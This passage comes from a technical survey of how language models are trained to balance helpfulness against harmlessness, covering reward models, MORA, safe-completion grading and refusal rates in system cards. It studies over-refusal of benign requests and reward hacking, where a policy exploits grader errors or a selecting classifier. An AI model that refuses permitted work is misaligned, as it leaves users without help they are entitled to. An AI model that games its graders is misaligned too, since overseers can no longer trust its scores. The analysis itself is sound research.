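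Any frontier drawn from these 25 models shows only the trade-offs that combining the two vectors can produce. As Rame and colleagues point out, the true frontier is unknown, because better data or another training algorithm might improve on every point found so far.

The comparison includes each method at only one setting. For the soup, this was λ = 0.5, although changing λ would have required no training. A soup weighted more towards helpfulness might have matched the preference vectors.

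Equal steps in a coefficient don't always produce equal changes in a score. When Rame and colleagues averaged two image-captioning models, one measure of caption quality changed linearly with the coefficient λ and the other changed quadratically. If a score rises with λ², the first half of the range brings only a quarter of the gain.

Equal changes in a score need not produce equal changes in behaviour either. Lowering an answer's cost score from +1 to −1 reduces the predicted chance that raters call it unsafe from 73% to 27%, while lowering it from −4 to −6 only reduces that chance from 1.8% to 0.2%. Users would find a slider easier to understand if it showed measured rates of harmful answers and refusals instead of η.

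Adding another preference also changes the balance. Liang and colleagues made a vector for emotionally supportive answers and trained their own preference model to score supportiveness. Adding the vector to the 3B model raised its supportiveness score from −1.92 to 6.49, but lowered helpfulness from 1.39 to 1.04 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.91. A developer would therefore have to repeat the sweep after each addition.

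### Changing the prompts instead

Huang, Lin and colleagues argued in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (May 2026) that methods which merge parameters or rebalance training only choose among compromises on a fixed frontier. They attributed this limit to the prompts in the training data. Each prompt has a single intent, either harmless or harmful, and when the intent is harmful, the model can stay safe only by giving up helpfulness.

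As evidence, they had a model write 16, 32 or 64 answers to each prompt. On harmful prompts, over 30% of the answers got the lowest helpfulness grade, 1 out of 5, and sampling more answers did not improve the best result. But the grader was told to ignore whether an answer was illegal or dangerous, so working instructions for making a bomb would get the top grade and a plain refusal the lowest. The grading therefore creates part of the conflict on such prompts, and more samples could not have removed it.

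The MORA method creates prompts that an answer can handle both helpfully and harmlessly. A language model merges a harmful request with an unrelated harmless one. In one example, a user wants a neighbour's legally parked car towed and also asks about a technique in cognitive behavioural therapy. The policy answers each of four versions of the prompt eight times, and a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labels each answer safe or unsafe. MORA keeps the version with the largest gap in reward score between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe one, then trains on that pair with DPO.

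The results below are for a Llama-3 model trained on general and safety data. The harmless rate is the share of answers to harmful requests from AdvBench that Llama-Guard-3-8B judged safe. The helpfulness win rate comes from a language model's grades of answers to ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval.

| Training | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
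| DPO, helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| DPO, harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Soup of DPO models | 60.4% | 67.3% |
| MO-ODPO (balance stated in the prompt) | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| MORA, both aims at once | 96.5% | 79.1% |

The soup did better than random mixing. Sending 42% of requests to the harmlessness-only model and the rest to the helpfulness-only model would match the soup's harmless rate, but with a win rate of only about 60%. MORA did better than each single-aim model at the aim that model was trained for. Training for one aim after the other gave a win rate of 73.2% with helpfulness last and 64.4% with harmlessness last, both below the helpfulness-only model's.

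These figures are good evidence that mixed prompts improve training, but they don't show that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is gone. When a request has only a harmful intent, the model still has to choose between the two. Llama-Guard-3-8B also selected the training answers, so MORA may have learned to score well on that classifier in particular.

The measures also cannot rule out over-refusal. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on AdvBench. A model that refuses ordinary requests would do badly on AlpacaEval, which may partly explain the harmlessness-only model's 35.9%. But AlpacaEval is much less likely to detect a model that refuses harmless questions because they sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Huang and colleagues also tested truthfulness, but they used the probabilities a model assigns to listed multiple-choice answers, so the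 model had no opportunity to refuse.

The study also doesn't report how often the model refuses the harmful part of a message and answers the rest, which is the skill MORA trains most directly. It gives one example, in which the model declined to explain how to make a bomb and then balanced the chemical equation for burning methane.

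## Reward models trained for one aim or for both

Anthropic's 2022 assistant learned from a single preference model for both aims, while Safe RLHF and many later methods used a separate model for each. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) compared the two approaches in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They started with six small language models, three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each on Anthropic's published comparisons in three ways, using only the helpfulness data, only the harmlessness data, or both. They ran each combination of language model and data three times, producing 54 reward models.

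Tanwar and Atanasova tested the reward models on 25 tasks from three public benchmarks: RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. In most tasks a model has to pick the better of two answers, but in RewardBench 2 it has to pick the best of several. They classed 17 tasks as tests of helpfulness and 8 as tests of harmlessness.

### Preferring refusals or preferring answers

XSTest, one of the sources of these tasks, contains harmful requests and harmless questions that sound dangerous. A good reward model should prefer refusals for the harmful requests and answers for the harmless questions. The table shows how often each type of model was right, averaged over the six architectures.

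| Test | Helpful models | Harmless models | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, refusal is better | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, answer is better | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| "Do Not Answer", refusal is better | 11.2% | 88.7% | 31.2% |
| Dangerous requests, refusal is better | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Average of 8 harmlessness tasks | 30.5% | 70.8% | 60.6% |
| Average of 17 helpfulness tasks | 51.3% | 43.9% | 50.3% |

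The harmless models gave the refusal a higher reward almost regardless of the question, and the helpful models gave the answer a higher reward. If a model ignored the prompt and rewarded the refusal more in 70% of pairs, it would score 70% on the first row and 30% on the second, for a sum of 100. The actual sums are about 104 for the harmless models, 103 for the helpful models and 150 for the mixed models, so only the mixed models had learned much about which requests should be refused.

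Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that mixed models often do worse than models trained for one aim. This is true when each mixed model is compared with a single-aim model on the tests for that aim. But five of the eight harmlessness tasks always call for a refusal and only two always call for an answer, so a model that scores refusals higher everywhere has an advantage in the average. On the helpfulness tasks, the mixed models scored only 1 point lower than the models trained for helpfulness alone.

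They failed most clearly on the third and fourth rows, where they preferred the wrong answer more than half the time. The balance of the training data may be partly responsible. The training set had 161,000 comparisons, which matches the size of Anthropic's full collection, most of which concerns helpfulness.

The XSTest results also matter for methods that add a helpfulness score to a harmlessness score. If one model nearly always scores the answer higher and the other nearly always scores the refusal higher, their rankings cannot show which requests are harmful. The sum can still work, but only if the size of the score gaps varies with the request. Tanwar and Atanasova did not test such a sum.

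### Behavioural retention

To measure how much the mixed models kept of what the specialists had learned, Tanwar and Atanasova define behavioural retention. They take all the cases that the helpful model, the harmless model or both got right, and calculate the share that the mixed model also got right:

retention = |mixed right and at least one specialist right| / |at least one specialist right|.

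The average was 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on harmlessness tasks, which the paper describes as low.

A mixed model would retain some of the specialists' correct verdicts by chance. If its correct verdicts were unrelated to theirs, it would be right equally often on the pairs they got right and on the rest, so its retention would equal its own accuracy. A coin toss, for example, would retain about half of the pairs. The mixed models' accuracy was 50.5% on helpfulness tasks and 61.0% on harmlessness tasks, and their retention exceeded these baselines by only 6 points and 1 point, respectively.

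Retention can hardly differ from accuracy on many of these tests, so that small excess doesn't show that the mixed models learned nothing from the same data. When there are only two answers and the specialists disagree, one specialist must be right. They disagree about most refusals, so nearly every pair counts as something the mixed model should have retained. On the XSTest pairs that call for refusal, retention was 86.4% and accuracy was 86.1%.

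Retention was high on ordinary instructions, up to 0.958 on one AlpacaEval task, and low on LLMBar's adversarial tasks, where the worse answer looks good but doesn't do what the user asked. On one of these tasks it was 0.238. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that joint training preserves simple behaviour but not more careful judgement. On the LLMBar task with 0.238 retention, the harmless models were right 74% of the time, compared with 23% for the helpful models and 21% for the mixed ones.

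However, the harmless models may have been right on LLMBar because of a general bias against full, polished answers. That would also explain why they were right only 18% of the time on the easiest AlpacaEval task, where they usually scored Alpaca-7B's answers above those of the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo. The mixed models may therefore have lost a bias that happened to help on LLMBar.

### Scores closer to zero

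Even when a mixed model ranked the answers correctly, its scores were closer to zero than a specialist's. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this as lower confidence and weaker calibration. But the scale of reward scores is arbitrary and can grow with longer training. The team kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy from each run, so the models may have had different amounts of training.

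Smaller gaps between answers' scores predict more even votes, but those predictions may be accurate. A well-calibrated model should have smaller gaps if it is less accurate. For example, if all gaps were the same size, they would be 0.85 points for such a model that was right 70% of the time and 0.58 for one that was right 64% of the time. Comparing the predicted preference rates with raters' actual choices, as Anthropic did in 2022, would show whether calibration had weakened.

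If the gaps shrink uniformly, this is easy to correct in RLHF by lowering the KL penalty. Uneven shrinkage would be more serious. If the gaps shrank more on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, RLHF would push the policy less strongly toward harmlessness.

### Switching off neurons

To look for the cause of the conflict, Tanwar and Atanasova examined the models' neurons, the small units inside each layer that respond to features of the text. For each specialist, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation, or strength of response, on the specialist's own kind of data. They then set those activations to zero, a procedure called ablation, and repeated the tests.

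The harmless models lost an average of 12 points on harmlessness tasks (12.9 in the paper's table), and the helpful models lost 7 points on helpfulness tasks. Each group improved slightly on the other aim. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons support one aim and suppress the other.

The individual results suggest a simpler explanation. For the harmless models, the 12-point loss combines falls of 22 to 30 points on six tasks with gains of about 25 points on the two that call for an answer:

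| XSTest pairs | Harmless models, intact | After ablation | Helpful models, intact | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal is better | 98.7% | 71.2% | 11.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer is better | 5.8% | 32.8% | 91.4% | 70.1% |

All four figures moved towards 50%. Ablation weakened each model's general preference without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Damaging any neurons that strongly affect the score could have the same effect. The team found that ablating random neurons had less effect than ablating its selection, but random neurons are also less active on average.

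Setting a usually active neuron to zero can also disrupt a model by giving later layers values they rarely receive. The team tried replacing each activation with its average as well. Five of the six harmless architectures then scored between 68% and 79% on Anthropic's test comparisons, no clear drop from the 70–74% that the intact models scored on validation data. The helpful models generally lost accuracy. The team relied on zero ablation because the averaging results varied so much, but those results leave some doubt about how much the harmless models needed the selected neurons.

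### Neurons shared by both aims

The neurons selected in the helpful and harmless models overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons drawn at random from the same layers. (The paper defines overlap as the shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set. By that definition the shared neurons would be 6.7% of the total, but the paper says under 5%.)

This is more overlap than random selection would produce, but the two specialists started from the same pretrained model, so a neuron that was highly active before training on comparisons may have stayed active in both. A better baseline would be the overlap between each specialist and the original model.

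Tanwar and Atanasova then removed different groups of neurons from the mixed models. Removing the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Removing the neurons found only in the harmless specialist lowered accuracy by 1.2 and 0.8 points, respectively, and removing those found only in the helpful specialist lowered it by 0.0 and 0.8 points.

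The small averages obscure a useful effect. Removing the harmless-only neurons lowered the mixed models' accuracy by 5.0 points on XSTest pairs that call for refusal and raised it by 6.2 points on pairs that call for an answer, because the models became more willing to prefer an answer. Removing the shared neurons lowered accuracy on both kinds of pair, by 25.5 and 5.8 points respectively, so the models became worse at deciding which requests to refuse. The shared neurons therefore seem to help with both aims, even if they also contain some conflict between them.

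#### Copying activations between models

The most direct test of conflict is activation patching. The team ran the same text through a specialist and a mixed model and replaced some of the mixed model's activations with the specialist's, once using the helpful specialist and once using the harmless one. A task scored +1 if both replacements moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if there was no effect.

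| Neurons replaced | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Random, for comparison | +0.38 | +0.09 |

On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons carried different information in the two specialists and pushed the mixed model in opposite directions, but there was no clear sign of this opposition on helpfulness tasks. The measure includes only the direction of a change, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one.

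The specialists score opposite answers higher on most refusal tasks, so some of their neurons must push the score in opposite directions. Patching suggests that the shared neurons do this, but it doesn't show that sharing them causes the mixed models' errors. To test that, researchers could train a mixed model that keeps the two aims in separate neurons and check whether it is more accurate.

### How much depends on size

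Anthropic's 2022 experiment with mixtures of comparisons found that large preference models handled both aims with little loss. Tanwar and Atanasova's validation results on Anthropic's data point the same way for one of their two model families:

| Architecture | Average of the two specialists | Mixed model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.5% | 64.4% | 6.1 |
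| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.5% | 68.5% | 4.0 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.1% | 73.2% | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.7% | 64.9% | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.7% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 70.6% | 64.7% | 5.9 |

The largest SmolLM2 model lost only 1 point when trained for both aims. It was also the best mixed model on XSTest, averaging 83% over the two kinds of pair, compared with 68% for the smallest SmolLM2. The GPT-2 models show no such trend, though the mixed results for GPT-2 large varied unusually widely between runs. Three sizes in one family are too few to establish a rule, but they give reason to doubt that the conflict would be as severe in reward models with tens of billions of parameters as it is in these small ones.

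### Opposed rankings in RMB

*RMB*, an earlier benchmark (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), suggested that even much larger reward models have difficulty doing well on both aims. It tested 19 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acting as judges, on real users' prompts, and used GPT-4's grades to decide which answers were better. Among the ten best models overall, the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings had a correlation of −0.57, so models that ranked high on one aim tended to rank low on the other.

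Choosing the ten best models may partly explain this opposition, because a model weak on one aim can only reach the top ten if it is strong on the other. Over all 19 models, the published scores give a correlation of about +0.67, so models that judged helpfulness better generally judged harmlessness better too. With only ten models, even unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.57, in either direction, nearly one time in ten.

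The result depends on the kind of test as well. The correlation among the top ten, calculated from the leaderboard, is about −0.67 when a model has to pick the best of several answers, but +0.08 when it compares pairs. Zhou and colleagues mention that some of the language models gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety policies, so their rankings may partly reflect those policies.

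### Does ranking accuracy predict the trained policy?

All these comparisons measure how well a reward model ranks existing answers. Developers care more about the policy they train with it, but Tanwar and Atanasova did not train any.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. They used ArmoRM as a stand-in for the true reward to measure both the reward models' accuracy and the policies' improvement. The correlation between accuracy and improvement was below 0.4, and negative in some settings. Win rates judged by a GPT model showed a similar pattern. The experiments measured general quality, so they don't show whether accuracy on refusals better predicts a policy's harmlessness.

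Part of the explanation is that some ranking errors do little damage. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's current average. If a reward model misranks two answers that score below that average, training still makes both less likely. Errors about answers that the policy almost never writes also have little effect.

An error in the reward can even help training. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer had 0.8 and all others had −1. When the mediocre answer was much more likely at the start, training on the true reward made the policy stall on it for a long time. Training on a false reward of −1 for the mediocre answer led the policy straight to the best one. A stock refusal could be like the mediocre answer in safety training, since it is easy to write and scores fairly well. Wrongly giving it a low score might help a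 policy find a better way to refuse, but it might also lead the policy to a harmful answer.

Shang and colleagues propose a looser measure of accuracy, which doesn't count a ranking error if all the worse answers score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement never reached 0.4.

A reward model's accuracy on existing answers also may not carry over to the answers a policy learns to write, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out. For example, *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that reason in text before judging. They had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, and each trained a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy's performance on general, science, coding and instruction-following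 tests collapsed.

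## Bounded safety and helpfulness scores in safe-completion training

A preference model's scores have no fixed limits because it is trained only on people's comparisons between answers. A developer can instead write rules for what counts as a safe answer and have a language model grade each answer against them on a bounded scale. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with two such grades, one for safety and one for helpfulness.

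### Judging the answer instead of the request

Earlier OpenAI models, including o3, learned to comply or refuse based on the request. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two versions of a question about igniting a material used in fireworks from a distance. When the question was worded like a physics exercise, o3 answered in full, giving currents, resistances and a list of parts. It refused the version that begins "Tell me how to light a pyrogen", although the information requested was the same.

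GPT-5 did not give the figures even in response to the first version. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier. OpenAI calls this kind of answer a safe-completion. The model learns from worked examples to choose among a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

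OpenAI also rewrote its rules on crime. Under the old rules, the model was supposed to refuse if the user seemed to want instructions for wrongdoing. It should now consider whether its answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so it may describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms. But if the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should withhold even general information that it would give to someone else.

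### Multiplying the two grades

Reinforcement learning follows the worked examples. One grader gives each answer a safety score s between 0 and 1, where 1 means full compliance with the rules, 0 means a severe or definite violation, and values in between mark minor or borderline ones. Another gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering a clear explanation and useful alternatives. The reward is

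r = h × s.

With invented scores for four possible answers to the fireworks question, the reward works out as follows:

| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward h × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with standards to consult and a checklist | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Full answer with every figure | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Detailed answer that lets a few figures slip | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

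The full answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and the constructive refusal gets five times as much as the bare one. But the answer that breaks the rules slightly gets the highest reward. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness within strict safety constraints, which multiplying the scores does not enforce. If the grader had given that answer 0.5 for safety, its reward would have been 0.45, less than the constructive refusal's. The balance therefore depends on how the grader scores borderline cases. A stricter developer could use h × s², which lowers that answer's reward to 0.32. The exponent has the same effect as the weight w in a sum of two rewards, because log(h × s^w) = log h + w log s.

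Multiplying the two scores makes the order of the answers depend on the scores' zero points but not on their units, the opposite of what happens in a weighted sum. Halving every helpfulness score halves every reward, which leaves the order unchanged and has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty. But if the grader gave a bare refusal 0 for helpfulness instead of 0.1, the refusal and the full set of instructions would both earn 0, so the reward would no longer favor the refusal. The worked examples reduce this risk because they teach the policy to write better refusals before reinforcement learning begins.

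The product also resembles the logical AND of Wang and colleagues, but their reward is the logarithm of a product and keeps falling as an answer gets worse. OpenAI's reward cannot fall below 0, so a recipe for a poison gets the same reward as any other definite violation.

A policy can also gain reward from a grader's mistakes while every score stays within its bounds. Suppose the grader misses 60% of one kind of violation and gives those answers a safety score of 1. A fully helpful answer that commits this violation then receives an average reward of 0.6, more than the constructive refusal.

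### The comparison with refusal training

To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training, one with refusals and one with safe-completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. These two models differ in many ways besides safety training, including general ability.

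Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times. Two-thirds of the prompts concerned illicit activity, and the rest concerned erotic content, hate or private information. A reasoning model labelled each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's rules, then rated the helpfulness of the safe ones:

- 1: no value, such as a bare refusal
- 2: general advice on safety or wellbeing
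- 3: a partial answer or useful alternatives
- 4: a full answer

It also sorted the prompts by apparent intent, with "dual-use" for requests that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

| Intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher with safe-completions | Small gain | 9 percentage points higher |
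| Malicious | About the same | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 percentage points higher |

The improvement in safety on dual-use requests is the best evidence for the method, because the user's intent in such requests is a poor predictor of the harm the answer could cause.

The large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests means less than it seems to, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with sensible advice scores 2 or 3. A model can therefore gain a point or more without doing any part of what the user asked. Training had rewarded this kind of indirect help. Anthropic's raters similarly marked down evasive answers. Yuan and colleagues also say that their classifier labelled some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious, so the category is broader than its name suggests.

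The helpfulness average excludes unsafe answers, so it can be misleading by itself. Suppose a model gives 40 full and safe answers worth 4 points each, 30 bare refusals worth 1 point each, and 30 harmful answers. Its safe answers average 2.7. If training turns the harmful answers into cautious ones worth 2 points each, the average falls to 2.5, although the model has improved. If training instead turns the refusals into harmful answers, the average rises to 4. In the controlled comparison, safety on dual-use requests rose along with helpfulness, so a shift from refusals to harmful answers doesn't explain the higher helpfulness there.

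#### How harmful the failures were

Another grader, which was not given OpenAI's rules, rated the harmfulness of each unsafe answer as negligible, low, moderate or high. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models in the controlled pair were about equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

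The severe share of unsafe answers can fall even if the number of severe answers doesn't. If 4 of 10 unsafe answers are severe and the model adds 10 mild ones, the severe share falls from 40% to 20%. This could have happened with malicious requests about illicit activity, where the safe-completion model in the controlled pair was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one and the team thought the extra failures were probably mild. However, the team also calculated harm severity over all answers, including safe ones, and found the same shift from severe to mild.

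#### People without the rulebook

The most useful check came from human reviewers, who compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit activity. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without seeing OpenAI's rules, so their ratings didn't depend on the standard that shaped the training reward. They rated safety from 0 to 3, and the team counted a 2 or 3 as safe.

| Pair | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful | Ties |
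|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusals | 87% | 30% | 17% |
| Controlled: safe-completions | 90% | 53% | 17% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% | 12% |

Safe-completions won about 62% of the helpfulness comparisons in both pairs, counting ties as half a win. The share of answers rated 0 (clearly unsafe) fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking. The human raters therefore agreed with the automatic graders that the method had improved helpfulness without reducing safety, at least for illicit activity.

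Other researchers want to keep a clear refusal and improve what surrounds it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes this approach and contrasts it with methods that replace the refusal with other safe content.

### Testing for over-refusal

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a short account of the method for general readers, notes that a model can be safe by refusing every request. Two public benchmarks test for over-refusal.

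XSTest, which also supplied some of Tanwar and Atanasova's tests of reward models, has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. The set is small because people wrote the prompts by hand. Each harmless prompt counts for 0.4 percentage points of the score on the harmless prompts.

OR-Bench avoids this problem by generating its prompts automatically. A language model rewrites harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound alarming, and other models filter out any rewrites that remain harmful. The benchmark has about 80,000 of these prompts, including a harder subset of about 1,000, plus 600 harmful prompts as a control. However, because the filtering relies on language models, if they miss a harmful prompt, a model that rightly refuses it loses a point.

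Safe-completions are hard to classify when counting refusals. GPT-5's reply about fireworks opens with an apology and a refusal, then offers several kinds of help. A grader that looks for stock phrases would classify it as a refusal, while one that considers the whole reply might classify it as a partial answer.

### Rates in current system cards

AI companies publish a system card, a report on tests of a model's abilities and safety, with each major release. Anthropic's cards give the share of rule-breaking requests that the model handles without causing harm (the harmless response rate) and the share of benign requests that it refuses (the refusal rate). OpenAI reports the share of answers that its rules allow (the safe completion rate) and separately tests whether the model refuses legitimate requests.

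The two rates can show a model moving along the frontier instead of beyond it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, the model rarely refused benign requests. Its harmless response rate on single messages was slightly lower than that of its predecessor, Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. When it used tools as an agent, it helped with benign and dual-use security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Claude Sonnet 5 had moved the other way. Anthropic found that on security tasks in Claude Code, its programming tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused benign requests more often.

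OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra claims a Pareto improvement in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding unnecessary refusals, but gives no rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and places Astra ahead of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It also reports that Astra is less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats, which a refusal rate would not measure.

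### Scores close to 100%

Percentages have the opposite weakness to unbounded reward scores, because good models all score close together just below the maximum. A rise in safe answers from 99.0% to 99.5% is only half a percentage point, but it halves the number of failures. Over a million harmful requests, that is 5,000 fewer harmful answers.

Published results have been in this range for some time. Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 and 98.76% for Opus 4.1. Although the rate rose by only 1.5 points, the failure rate fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 99.78%. It also refused 0.23% of benign requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Its refusal rate was more than four times that of Sonnet 4.5, although all three models answered over 99.7% of the benign requests.

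Converting such scores to log-odds, the scale behind Elo ratings, spreads them out again. Log-odds suit harm better than helpfulness because the number of failures matters most for harm. However, a perfect score has infinite log-odds.

Rare failures make the two models hard to compare on any scoring scale. On 1,000 prompts, the models would fail 10 and 5 times on average, a difference that chance could easily produce. An evaluator would need about 4,700 independent prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

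Repeated attacks separate strong models more efficiently than single attacks do. In one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lets an attacker adapt over several turns and make n attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. If the attempts were independent, a model that resists 99.0% of single attempts would pass a 100-attempt test 37% of the time, while one that resists 99.5% would pass 61% of the time.

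### Harder prompts and the choice of grader

Developers also respond to saturated tests by writing harder ones. Anthropic added more difficult safety tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI introduced a test set of difficult conversations based on real ChatGPT use after its standard tests became relatively saturated. It warns that error rates on this set don't represent ordinary traffic.

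OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, which favours new models. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally safe, and each independently fails a random 10% of prompts. If the evaluator keeps only the prompts that the old model failed, the new model will pass about 90% of them. Real failures overlap much more because some prompts are hard for every model, but part of a new model's lead may still come from the selection.

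The same caution applies to jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. According to the Astra system card, lower scores are expected for past GPT models because attacker models wrote the fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat them. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. These prompts test whether Astra also resists unfamiliar attacks, but they don't remove the older models' disadvantage.

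When safety scores are near the maximum, the grader's errors can be as common as the model's. Suppose a grader misses 20% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of safe ones. If a model's true failure rate halves from 1.0% to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only from 1.30% to 0.90%, and a perfect model would still appear to fail 0.5% of the time. Companies also grade against their own rules, so a 99% score on an Anthropic test is not equivalent to a 99% score on an OpenAI test. OpenAI cautions against comparing most scores even across its own system cards, because its policies, graders and prompts change.

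Finally, the rates depend on which parts of a product the evaluator tests. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its public chat site, which includes safety instructions in every conversation, than through the programming interface without them. Many products also run classifiers, separate models that can block a request or an answer. OpenAI's main safety tests exclude such safeguards, as do Anthropic's agent tests of Opus 5.5. This is a sensible way to study the model, but it can understate over-refusal for users, because a classifier may block a harmless request that the model would have answered. Anthropic says that the classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1 will keep blocking some benign cybersecurity work, because it chose a wider safety margin while it improves them.
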